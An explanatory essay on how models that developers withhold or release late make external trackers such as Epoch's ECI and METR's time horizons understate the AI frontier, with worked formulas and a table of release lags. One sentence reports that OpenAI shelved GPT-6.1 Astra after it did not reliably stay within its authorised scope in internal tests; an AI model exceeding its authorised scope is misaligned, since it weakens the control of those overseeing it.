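# How unreleased AI models bias outside measurements of AI progress

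## How outsiders measure the AI frontier, and which models they can see

Most public estimates of how capable AI is, and how quickly it is improving, come from a few organisations that do not build leading AI models. These external trackers measure progress by testing models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or by collecting test results that others have published. They can miss the most capable models because developers finish models before releasing them, and keep some for their own staff or a few chosen partners. The true frontier is the most capable AI model that exists at a given date, whether or not anyone outside its developer knows of it. The visible frontier is the most capable model that a given tracker has scored and published by that date. When the visible frontier trails the true one, public estimates understate how capable AI has become and may also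 misstate how quickly it is improving.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and reported its test scores, but did not release it to the public. Trackers had to decide whether to count it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd looked for signs of a speed-up that spring and found no official score for the model from the tracker Epoch AI. The answer to his question depended partly on who had scored the model. The outsiders' estimates he used instead put it on the existing trend, while Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index (the AECI), which includes internal benchmarks, suggested six months of progress in two months.

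### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The simplest way to follow progress is to watch scores on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, but this stops working quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces scores on MMLU, a 2020 exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, close to the highest score the exam's faulty questions allow, so a slightly better model and a much better one now get similar scores.

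Epoch AI, a research organisation, works around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's benchmark results into a single score. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It relies on overlap between the sets of benchmarks that different models have been tested on. The paper's data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

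Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the statistics. Each AI model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and they combine as follows:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the scores. A benchmark on which strong models do badly therefore gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that does well on it gets a high capability estimate even if it was never tested on easier benchmarks. Educational testers use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare pupils who took different exams. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5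 (August 2025) at 150.

Epoch AI's worked example uses two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.08 for WeirdML and a steeper 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same curves can be used to estimate a model's ECI from its score, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, whose raw scores can't be compared directly. A model with only an ARC-AGI score of 25% would have an ECI of about 140, and a model with only a WeirdML score of 59% would have an ECI of about 150. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a ten-point gap represents more than eight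 months of progress.

Epoch reports each ECI score with a 90% interval. For the newest models, the interval extends about three points either way, which equals between two and three months of progress at the current rate. Scores also change when Epoch refits the whole system on new data. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores for the two leading models as 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By 1 September, Epoch's data listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. Comparing ECI scores from different months can therefore introduce an error of a point or two from the refitting alone.

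### METR's time horizon

METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, California, publishes the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR starts from a collection of tasks, mostly in software and AI engineering. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 of them, running from one second to more than 20 hours. Lee describes how METR hired programmers and timed them: one task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip, takes a human about eight hours. METR then runs each AI model on each task, around eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and records how often it succeeds. The last step fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape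 that Epoch uses, to success against task length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, explains that the fit estimates two quantities for a model: the 50% horizon h, and a parameter β for how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. With task length t on a logarithmic scale, the curve amounts to this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A model with h = 4 hours and β = 1 should complete four-hour tasks half the time, one-hour tasks 80% of the time and 16-hour tasks 20% of the time, so its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. With β = 0.5, the curve is flatter, and the 80% horizon drops to 15 minutes while the 50% horizon stays at four hours. Real models look more like the flatter case. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

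Part of that spread comes from the fitted curve rather than the model. METR warns that the fit is very sensitive to how models do on the easiest tasks. A few failures there tend to flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The largest of these changes would put Todd's figures for Opus 4.6 at roughly 9 hours for the 50% horizon and 2 hours for the 80% horizon. Estimates for the newest models are also less certain because the task collection has too few long tasks. Lee reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

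The time horizon and the ECI agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain in the ECI roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This agreement is some reassurance that both trackers measure something real, but it doesn't help with hidden models, because a model that neither tracker has scored can't make them disagree.

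### Released, withheld and used at home

A released model is one that the general public or any paying customer can use. A model in limited release is available only to selected partners or testers. An unreleased model is available only to its developer and any evaluators the developer admits.

One trained model can be both released and in limited release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as "the same underlying model". Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos 5.2 is available to organisations that apply and pass verification. A model's release status can also reverse. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use", then suspended access to it and to its limited-release counterpart, Mythos 5, and later restored both.

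Safeguards, as well as access, affect what a tracker can measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outsiders tested Fable 5, prompts that triggered the safeguards never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In the programming interface, which most evaluators used, the tester got a refusal and had to either retry on Opus 4.8 or mark the task as failed. Even after a model is released, a tracker that scores the public version may therefore underestimate what the underlying model can do.

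Writers define internal deployment in two ways. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve the term for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization", so every internally deployed model is unreleased by definition. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately drop that restriction. They count any model that does privileged work inside its developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Their definition is more useful for measurement because it separates who can use a model from what its developer does with it.

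A developer can also use a released model internally, and may get more out of it than customers do. Staff can spend more computing power on each task, which Charnock and colleagues note can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute alone would suggest. Stix and colleagues add that the internal version may have different safeguards, tools and permissions. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used its coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. Someone could score every model in existence and still miss this kind of advantage. This gap between insiders and outsiders is separate from the gap between the true frontier and the visible one, and an estimate that combines them will attribute too much to hidden models.

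Versions of the same model can differ in capability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3 in METR's November 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic. On his reading, METR received an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The study's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is for another internal model, Model 4.

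### How a model gets onto the charts

The trackers have different requirements for scoring a model. Under Epoch's methodology as of 1 December 2026, a model qualifies once at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fit uses only benchmark scores, with no information about release date, developer or computing power. Epoch also accepts scores from developers' own reports. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, and says that Epoch offsets this with its own test runs and with independently run leaderboards, which publish results regardless of the outcome. In principle, then, a developer could get an unreleased model onto the ECI by reporting enough scores.

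METR needs access to a model to measure it, because about 85% of its tasks are private and its estimates rest on its own runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's chart as covering "public frontier AI models" and warns that, with limited capacity, METR may measure a model some time after release or skip it. METR has not kept strictly to public models, and in May 2026 it added an early version of Mythos Preview. METR can also lose access to older models. When it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

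Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, also relies on its own runs. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* states that the company itself runs every component benchmark of its field indexes (law, finance and so on). For its general Intelligence Index, it sometimes tests models before release. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 for Anthropic this way, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for blocked prompts, but published the score of 64.9 on launch day, so early access did not put a result on the public record before release.

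| Tracker | What it needs to score a model | Developer-reported scores | Models outside general release | Date on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (ECI) | At least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9; its published rule does not mention release | Accepts them, alongside its own runs and independent leaderboards | No Mythos Preview in the data of 1 September 2026 | Release date |
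| METR (time horizon) | Access to run the model on its own, mostly private tasks | Relies on its own runs | Mainly public models; added an early Mythos Preview in May 2026 | Release date in trend analyses |
| Artificial Analysis | Access to run the benchmarks itself | Relies on its own runs for its field indexes | Tested Fable 5 before release, published at launch | Launch day, for Fable 5 |

A model enters the record on its release date, so one that its developer finished in January and released in June is dated June. The recorded dates can also be imprecise. For example, Epoch's table gives the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo a release date of 25 January 2024.

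Trend lines add a further filter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains that Epoch and METR by default fit their trends only to models that beat every earlier release on the day they came out. Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly missed this cutoff in February 2026, when it scored 155.0 on the ECI, because GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.1 two months earlier. The filter makes sense for a record of releases, but it can leave out delayed models. If a developer holds back a model that leads the world and a rival releases a better one first, the held-back model never enters the trend, and the line doesn't show that the frontier had moved earlier. Epoch checked its finding of an acceleration against three other ways of preparing the data and got broadly the same answer. All of them start from release dates, so the check could not have detected the effect of holding models back.

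### Where Mythos Preview went, and where the ECI stands

Epoch had given Mythos Preview no general ECI score by 1 September 2026. Its table of that date lists about 230 models, with April 2026 entries running from Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B on the 2nd to Mistral Medium 3.5 on the 28th. The April entries include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but not Mythos Preview. The June ranking reported by ProPakistani is consistent with this, because Fable 5 set a new record in it at 161 and could not have done so if Mythos Preview had scored higher two months before.

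Thin data seems a likelier reason than lack of contact for Mythos Preview's absence from Epoch's index. The hugobowne page *Epoch AI*, a third-party digest that draws on Anthropic's documentation, lists Epoch and METR among the organisations that tested the model before release. According to Epoch's FAQ, when a model is missing, Epoch is probably still trying to obtain more benchmark scores. The gap would look the same if Epoch waited for general release before adding models to the index, but Epoch does not apply such a rule everywhere. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which covers its separate database of AI models, requires reliable documentation that a model exists and that it was actually trained, and does not list release among those conditions. A model can therefore be in that database but not in the index.

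The entry rule may also get harder to meet as models improve. On the ARC-AGI curve from Epoch's example, the expected score passes 90% at an ECI of about 156, so a stronger model's score would normally be too high to count as one of the four mid-range scores it needs. It would need results from newer, harder tests. If few outsiders can run the model, those results may take longest to arrive.

Outsiders filled the gap by converting Anthropic's AECI figures to Epoch's scale, which gave about 161 for Mythos Preview. Todd passes on a warning that this is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic anchored its scale to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch did. The hugobowne digest gives a deeper reason for caution, which is that most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal and overlap too little with the public data for its scores to be directly comparable with Epoch's. At face value,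 the estimate would put Mythos Preview about level with GPT-5.5 Pro in the June ranking, so the conversion error could determine which model ranks higher.

In the data of 1 September 2026, the visible frontier on the ECI was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released over the summer, scored slightly lower, at 161.1 and 161.6. The frontier figure is already out of date, since Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, none of which appears in the September table. Epoch's trend line, extrapolated to 3 December 2026, gives 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0 for a model that sets a new record on release.

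## How a release delay becomes an error in level or in speed

A tracker that scores only released models shows the frontier as it stood some months earlier. A steady delay makes AI look less capable than it is, but the measured speed of progress is still correct if the true speed is constant. If the delay changes or progress accelerates, the measured speed is wrong too.

### A steady delay lowers the level

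Take a single developer that releases every model after the same lag, L, and a tracker that scores each model on the day it comes out. Let F(t) be the true frontier on date t and P(t) the visible frontier. The newest model the tracker can score on that date is one the developer finished a time L earlier, so:

P(t) = F(t − L)

If the true frontier rises by g points a year, it has risen by g × L since then:

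level bias = F(t) − P(t) = g × L

The ECI rises 14 points a year, so a hypothetical four-month lag gives a level bias of 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points. That is more than the roughly three points by which Epoch's 90% interval extends on either side of a new model's score. The interval reflects uncertainty only about models Epoch has scored, so it doesn't account for models Epoch hasn't scored. Slow scoring adds to the delay. If METR took two months after release to measure a model, its chart would lag by as much as if the developer had released the model two months later.

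Because models arrive one at a time, g × L is the average gap over time, not the gap on any particular day. Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months, each seven points better than the last, and releases each one after four months. Its best model is then seven points ahead of its best released model for those four months, and there is no gap for the two months after each release. The average is again 4.7 points.

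The same arithmetic can convert a gap in points into a gap in months. Epoch AI has compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed models. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed by an average of 8 points. Dividing by 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months, but Epoch's own estimate is four. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of refits on resampled scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher central score, the estimated lag rose to six months. A lag in months therefore depends partly on how the analyst treats near-ties. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too small, because leading closed developers do not always release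 their most capable models.

### A changing delay distorts the speed

With a constant lag, the visible frontier follows the same line as the true one, only later. Both rise by g points a year, so the slope bias is zero. If the lag itself changes over time, the visible frontier is F(t − L(t)), and its slope becomes:

measured slope = g × (1 − dL/dt)

Here dL/dt is the rate at which the lag grows, in years per year. The slope bias, the true rate minus the measured one, is g × dL/dt.

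Suppose the lag grows from two months to six within a year. On 1 January, the tracker's best model is one that a developer finished at the start of November. A year later, it is one finished at the start of July. The two models are only eight months apart, so the tracker records eight months of progress over twelve months. It measures two thirds of the true speed, or 9.3 points a year instead of the true 14. If the lag shrank from six months to two, the tracker would record sixteen months of progress over twelve and show 18.7 points a year. If developers stopped releasing models altogether, the lag would grow by a month every month, and the measured slope would fall to zero while work inside the laboratories continued.

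This error shrinks as the record gets longer. Over T years, the average measured slope is g × (1 − ΔL/T), where ΔL is the total change in the lag. Four extra months of lag lower the slope measured over one year by a third, but lower the slope measured over five years by only a fifteenth. The lag can keep distorting a long trend only if it keeps growing or shrinking, and it can't fall below zero.

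That limit means a shorter lag between training and release may explain a little of the acceleration in the ECI, but it can't plausibly explain most of it. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024. For a true rate of 6 to look like 14, the lag would have had to shrink by about sixteen months every year. Over the 21 months that Epoch's trend covers, it would have had to shrink by more than two years in total, so the leading models of September 2024 would have been finished in 2022 or earlier.

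The frequency of releases has a similar effect. If a laboratory's best internal version improves continuously and it releases a snapshot every six months, the latest snapshot is on average three months older than it would be with constant updates. Monthly snapshots reduce that extra age to two weeks. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* notes that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress, and Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models. The effect appears to be small in the ECI data. Records came about 65 days apart up to October 2025 and about 41 days apart from then until June 2026, which cuts the average extra age by 12 days. That would exaggerate the slope by about 4% over the roughly ten months between the midpoints of those two periods.

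### Acceleration makes a steady delay misleading

A constant lag gives the right slope only if the true slope is constant. When progress is speeding up, the tracker reports the speed of L months ago, which was lower. If the growth rate rises by a points a year with each year that passes, then:

measured slope = current growth rate − a × L

Suppose the growth rate climbs evenly from 14 to 28 points a year over twelve months, while the lag stays at four months. At the end of the year, the tracker shows 23.3 points a year instead of 28. The level bias has also grown, from 4.7 points to 8.6, even though developers are releasing models as quickly as before. If the growth rate doubled overnight, the chart would still show the old rate for four months, and analysts would then need several new models to tell the change from noise.

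Most AI research happens inside the leading laboratories, which makes it hard for outsiders to get a strong sense of the rate of progress, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate Anthropic's rate of progress. On the AECI, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed its higher figure to data on new models that Anthropic had not yet launched.

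Taken at face value, the estimates show that leaving out the newest models lowered Anthropic's measured speed by about a tenth. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. The added models may matter more for the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. A single jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart until later models arrive, and the first of those were still unreleased.

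### The same error in time horizons

Time horizons grow by doubling, so a delay multiplies the error instead of adding to it. If the horizon doubles every D months, then over a lag of L months it doubles L/D times:

true horizon = visible horizon × 2^(L/D)

The table applies this to three illustrative lags and two doubling times. A doubling time of four months corresponds roughly to a gain of 14 ECI points a year, and seven months represents a slower period.

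| Release lag | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times the visible horizon | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |

With a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, a visible horizon of 14 hours would mean a true horizon of 28 hours. This agrees with the ECI calculation, in which the same lag hid 4.7 points, because five points correspond to about one doubling. The multiplier is the same for the 50% and 80% horizons if both double at the same pace. It grows faster with the lag when progress is faster. Going from a four-month to an eight-month lag doubles it in the left-hand column but raises it by only about half in the right-hand column.

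A changing lag affects the measured doubling time, which becomes D / (1 − dL/dt), where D is the true doubling time and L is the lag. If the lag grows from two months to six over a year, a true doubling time of four months is measured as six. If the lag shrinks from six months to two over a year, it is measured as three.

A twofold difference in horizon is hard to notice on METR's chart. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a thirteenfold range, so a later model with twice the horizon could easily have an overlapping interval. Random error of this kind is as likely to put a model too high as too low, so averaging over many models reduces it. Averaging doesn't remove the error from a release lag, because the lag biases every estimate of the current frontier downward.

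### Rivals' releases limit the level bias

When several developers compete, the leader is the one with the best existing model. The leader's own level bias is the gap between its best existing model and its best scored model.

The industry-wide bias can't be larger than the leader's own. Write F for the leader's best model, P₁ for its best scored model and P for the best scored model from anyone. The leader is one of the developers that count towards P, so P is at least as high as P₁. Subtracting the larger number leaves the smaller difference:

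F − P ≤ F − P₁

The two sides are equal when the leader also has the best scored model. The industry-wide bias is smaller when a rival's scored model is ahead of the leader's.

Epoch's scores for June 2026 show how much the bias can differ between one laboratory and the whole industry. On 8 June, Anthropic's best model in Epoch's data was Claude Opus 4.8, at 157.7, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was at 161.7. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, the next day, so it must already have had the model. If Fable 5 was then the best model anywhere, the level bias was 4.8 points for Anthropic and 0.8 for the industry. Someone following Anthropic alone would have been about four months behind, and someone following the whole industry about three weeks. If some laboratory had an even better model, the industry's bias was larger.

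Mythos Preview's apparent leap on the AECI, which caused alarm and prompted the essay *Over eight months of progress in two*, came from comparing Anthropic's models only with one another. Adding Mythos Preview to Epoch's industry-wide trend, at the outsiders' estimate of 161, would raise the slope only from 14.2 to about 14.4 points a year. The change is small because OpenAI had set the previous three records and set another that same month, and because one more model has little influence on a line fitted to 21 months of data.

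This limit doesn't apply to errors in speed. Imagine that the leader's hidden model scores 166 at the start of a year and 180 at the end, while its best released model goes from 158 to 172. The gap stays at 8 points, so the leader's released models show the correct rise of 14 points a year. Suppose a rival's released model also scores 165 at the start and 170 at the end. The visible frontier then rises from 165 to 172, or 7 points, which is half the true speed. The industry-wide level bias never exceeds the leader's 8 points, but it grows from 1 point to 8 during the year because the rival starts close to the leader's hidden model and then falls behind.

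### Dating models by release or by training

An analyst who knows when developers finished their models can plot each one at the end of its training instead of at its release. If every model had the same lag L, this would shift the line left by L without changing its slope. If the lags differed, it would also correct the slope. The level would then be right for past dates, but the chart would still stop short of the present because it would not yet include models finished in the last few months.

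The date assigned to OpenAI's o3 affects estimates of both the level and the speed of AI progress. Epoch's data for its open-weight comparison list a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. In December, the best released model on the ECI was OpenAI's o1, at 142.7. If the version of o3 that OpenAI announced that month was as good as the one it released in April, which scored 147.1, the true frontier was at least 4.4 points higher. Moving o3 to December in Epoch's trend lowers the slope from 14.2 to 13.1 points a year. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also drops out of the trend, because it no longer beats every earlier model. The slope falls because o3 is near the start of the series, so moving it earlier raises the left end of the line. Moving one of the latest models earlier would make the line steeper.

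METR had end-of-training dates for Anthropic's newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives July 2026 for Model 2, August to September for Model 3 and September to October for Model 4. The ranges show that the end of training can be a matter of judgement, particularly when a developer keeps several versions of a model.

Plotting some models by release date and others by the end of their training creates a false acceleration. Suppose the true frontier rises by a steady 14 points a year and every model is released four months after its training ends. Released models, plotted by release date, lie 4.7 points below the true frontier. An unreleased model, plotted by the end of its training, lies on the true frontier, so it appears 4.7 points above the trend. A one-year chart that starts with a released model and ends with an unreleased one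 therefore shows a speed of 18.7 points a year instead of 14.

On a rough comparison of the start and end of the year, plotting the released models about six weeks late relative to the unreleased ones would be enough to produce the whole increase in Anthropic's rate from 1.7 to 1.9. Whether METR's figure contains this error depends on how METR dated the released models. The error would not overturn the finding of an acceleration, because the 1.7 did not rely on the newest models.

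Two weeks after its Anthropic assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a broader update based on evaluations of public models. The two publications can give different rates of progress and both be correct, because the update covers public models from across the industry, while the earlier assessment includes a single company's unreleased models.

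### Developers do not withhold models at random

The derivation so far assumes that developers eventually release every model. Some models never come out, and the effect depends on why. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. The observed values are then a poor guide to the missing ones.

The frontier depends only on the best model, so the number of hidden models is a poor guide to the bias. Shelving four models because they are weaker than the developer's current product adds nothing to the level bias, but holding back one because it is dangerously capable may add a great deal. Epoch AI lists safety, commercial and competitive reasons for not releasing the most capable models. Withholding a model for commercial reasons can add little bias if the model performs poorly, or a larger bias if it performs very well but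 costs too much to run at scale. The reason may also concern only one field, so a model withheld for its skill at hacking may lead by a wide margin in cybersecurity but by very little on a general index such as the ECI.

Fitting a line through the released models and assuming that the withheld ones lie on it can misjudge the withheld models when developers choose them by capability. In an invented example, new models scatter around the true trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and developers withhold the best quarter as too dangerous. The withheld models average 2.5 points above the true trend and the released ones average 0.8 points below it, so the fitted line is too low. An analyst who places the withheld models on that line underestimates them by about 3.4 points on average, or nearly three months of progress. If developers withheld the weakest quarter instead,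 the same method would overestimate the withheld models by the same amount.

Withholding of this kind changes the slope when it starts partway through the record. In the example, the fitted line would be accurate for the early years and too low for the later ones, so progress would appear to slow. A fixed danger threshold has a stronger effect. Suppose developers held back every model that scored above 165 until they had better safeguards. The visible frontier would stop at 165 while the true one kept rising by 14 points a year, and outsiders could mistake the threshold for a technical limit. Once the safeguards were ready, developers would release the backlog all at once, and progress would appear to jump.

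A capability threshold for release also makes rivals' releases less effective at limiting the bias. If one developer delays a model for its own reasons, such as a shortage of computing power to serve customers, a competitor can release a similar model and keep the visible frontier close to the true one. But if the delay is due to the capability itself, every developer that reaches that level has the same reason to wait. For the strongest models, the industry-wide bias can then be almost as large as the leader's own.

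## How long models stay hidden before release

Outsiders usually know when a model came out, but not when its developer finished it. Four dates would show how long a model stayed hidden: when its training ended, when the developer's own staff started using it, when anyone outside first got access, and when it reached general release. The release lag is the time from the end of training to general release. The table gives the known dates for fifteen models, none of which has all four. A dash marks a missing date.

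| Model | Training finished | Internal use | First outside access | General release | Known lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "Unreleased 2022" | 2022 | — | — | None by November 2026 | Nearly 4 years or more |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (pretraining only) | — | — | March 2023 | About 7 months from pretraining |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024 | — | — | June 2024, improved version October 2024 | 2 to 5 months, or 6 to 9 |
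| OpenAI o1 | — | — | — | September 2024 | About 10 months from the research project |
| OpenAI o3 | By December 2024 | — | — | April 2025 | Nearly 4 months from announcement |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By summer 2025 | — | — | None by late August 2025 | Open |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 27 March 2026 | About March 2026 | By 27 March 2026 | None planned | No release |
| Claude Fable 5 | — | — | Before release | 9 June 2026 | — |
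| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | By mid-August 2026 | — | None planned as of August 2026 | More than 3 months by 5 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | By 7 August 2026 | Before release | From 3 September 2026 | 27 days or more |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August to September 2026 | — | By October 2026 | After 5 November 2026, as a variant | 5 weeks or more |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September to October 2026 | By October 2026 | — | None by 5 November 2026 | Open |
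| OpenAI's mathematics model | — | By September 2026 | — | None by 6 October 2026 | Open |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | — | By September 2026 | — | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Open |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | — | — | — | Shelved by October 2026 | No release |

### The starting date is often a guess

GPT-4 finished pretraining about seven months before its release, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so the finished GPT-4 was less than seven months old when it came out. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that OpenAI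 reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release. Some of that work probably changed the model, so it is hard to say exactly when OpenAI finished it.

Shlegeris also counts ten months of secrecy for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from November 2023, when a research project called Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. The ten months measure how long OpenAI kept quiet about its method, which was to use reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to make the model reason in steps. OpenAI may have trained the model it released much later than November, so the release lag of o1 itself was probably shorter.

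The lag between training and release is also unclear for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic released two versions under that name, the first in June 2024 and an improved one in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. The lag was two to five months if he meant the June version, and six to nine if he meant the October one.

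Accounts disagree about which OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. Field and colleagues describe it as a version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Acharya and Delaney, in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), describe a separate model that would stay unreleased for months. Acharya and Delaney's account is more convincing because they wrote within weeks of GPT-5's launch and contrasted the two models directly. If the model was GPT-5, the delay was only weeks.

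For models from 2026, the earliest known date is often only the day outsiders first heard of them. On 27 March 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described leaked drafts in which Anthropic announced that it had finished training the model. Anthropic confirmed that selected customers were already testing it. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Shlegeris, staff had begun using the model about a month before that.

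Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, one of two configurations of what it calls a new large language model. The public therefore waited at least two and a half months for a model of that class, and longer if Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview well before the leak.

Some independent testers now get access to models long before the public does. From February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR describes the study in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

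### Why developers hold models back

Leading models spend months inside their developers for safety testing, capability evaluation and refinement, according to the essay in AI Frontiers. In 2026, developers also delayed several models because of what the models could do, particularly in hacking. According to leaked drafts, Anthropic planned a slow rollout of Mythos, starting with customers who would test its uses in cybersecurity. The company feared a wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. It split its next model into the public Fable 5 and the limited-release Mythos 5, citing the model's powerful capabilities.

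Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* reported in August that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model was too capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

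Cost and timing also affect how long a model stays unreleased. The leaked drafts described Mythos as very expensive to serve, and Anthropic said it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. The Decoder expected Anthropic and OpenAI to time the release of their strongest models to suit their planned IPOs.

Developers may never intend to release some internal models. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, although it appeared more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Xataka reported that Anthropic considered it too powerful for the public but still rated the overall risk of serious harm as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes another internal model, Model 1, as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not expect to use it widely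 even internally. Withholding Model 1 hides very little, because outsiders already knew of models about as good.

United Daily News reported in October 2026 that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. That month, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it has held back. The companies' reasons for these decisions are less clear.

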